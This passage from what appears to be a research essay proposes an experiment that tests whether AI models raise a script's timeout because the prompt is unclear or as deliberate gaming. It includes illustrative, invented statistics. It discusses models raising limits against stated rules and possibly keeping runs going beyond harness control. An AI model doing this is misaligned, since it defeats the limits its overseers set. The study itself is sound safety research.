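### A rerun that would separate the readings

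A new experiment could replace some of this guesswork. The design below is an original proposal, and its results are invented to show the arithmetic.

Researchers would give a model an experiment script that needs three hours but contains a two-hour timer, then tell the model that the run had timed out. In half of the runs, only the script would keep time, and in the other half, the harness would enforce the same limit from outside. The researchers would state in half of the prompts that the limit is fixed and leave any mention of it out of the rest. They would run each of the four combinations 100 times.

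An edit that raises the limit would have a different meaning in each condition:

| | Prompt silent about the limit | Prompt declares the limit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the script keeps time | The run finishes, but the model may have been free to change the limit | The run finishes against a stated rule, a clear case of gaming |
| The harness keeps time too | The run times out again, a failed repair | The run times out again, and the model has disobeyed for no gain |

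Suppose that only the script keeps time, and that the model raises the limit in 20 of 100 runs with the silent prompt and in 5 of 100 with the fixed limit. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The difference of 15 percentage points is about 3.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points. If the prompt had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand experiments.

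Such a result would suggest that the unclear prompt explains most of the edits, because three quarters of them would disappear once the prompt stated the rule. The remaining five would need another explanation, such as inattention to the prompt or a disregard for limits. If the counts were 20 and 18 instead, the unclear prompt would explain very few of the edits, and the developers' word "bypass" would seem much more apt.

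The design would miss a small effect. If a model raised the limit in 60% of runs and the new prompt lowered that to 54%, a drop about the size of the one in *BAITBENCH*, the difference would be less than one standard error. Researchers would need more than 1,000 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

They should also use more than one script, since a model might behave unusually on one slow experiment. Ten scripts with ten runs each would still make 100 runs, but runs of the same script tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 3.3 standard errors would shrink to about 2.4. Using the same ten scripts in every condition would recover some of the lost precision. Testing several wordings of the fixed-limit notice would also help, since one sentence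 changed the chess results so much.

The timer's location should not affect the model's first edit, because the model sees the same script and message either way. It matters after that, because when the harness also keeps time, raising the limit in the script fails and the same error comes back. A model making ordinary repairs might then shorten the experiment, while one applying a familiar fix out of habit might raise the limit again. If the model instead looked for a way to keep the experiment running beyond the harness's control, that would be much better evidence of resource seeking than anything in the 2024 screenshots.

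At a rate of 20%, only about 20 runs per condition would reach this second step. That is too few for a precise comparison, since an even split among them would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Researchers could reduce the standard error to 5 points by starting 100 runs from a prepared history in which the limit had already gone up once without success.

Most of this would take little computing time. To study the first edit, the researchers can give the model the time-out message immediately and read its reply, which avoids the 800 processor-hours it would take to wait two hours in each of 400 runs. To check whether an edit works, they could shorten the experiment and its limit from hours to minutes.

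Choosing a model is harder. Companies can withdraw models they offer only online, as they did Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, but anyone with enough hardware can still run the open-weight versions of DeepSeek Coder and Llama-3.1 405b. A rerun with a 2026 model would be easier to arrange and probably more useful for safety, but it would be weak evidence about what happened in 2024, because a newer model might understand the time limit better and still be more willing to change it.
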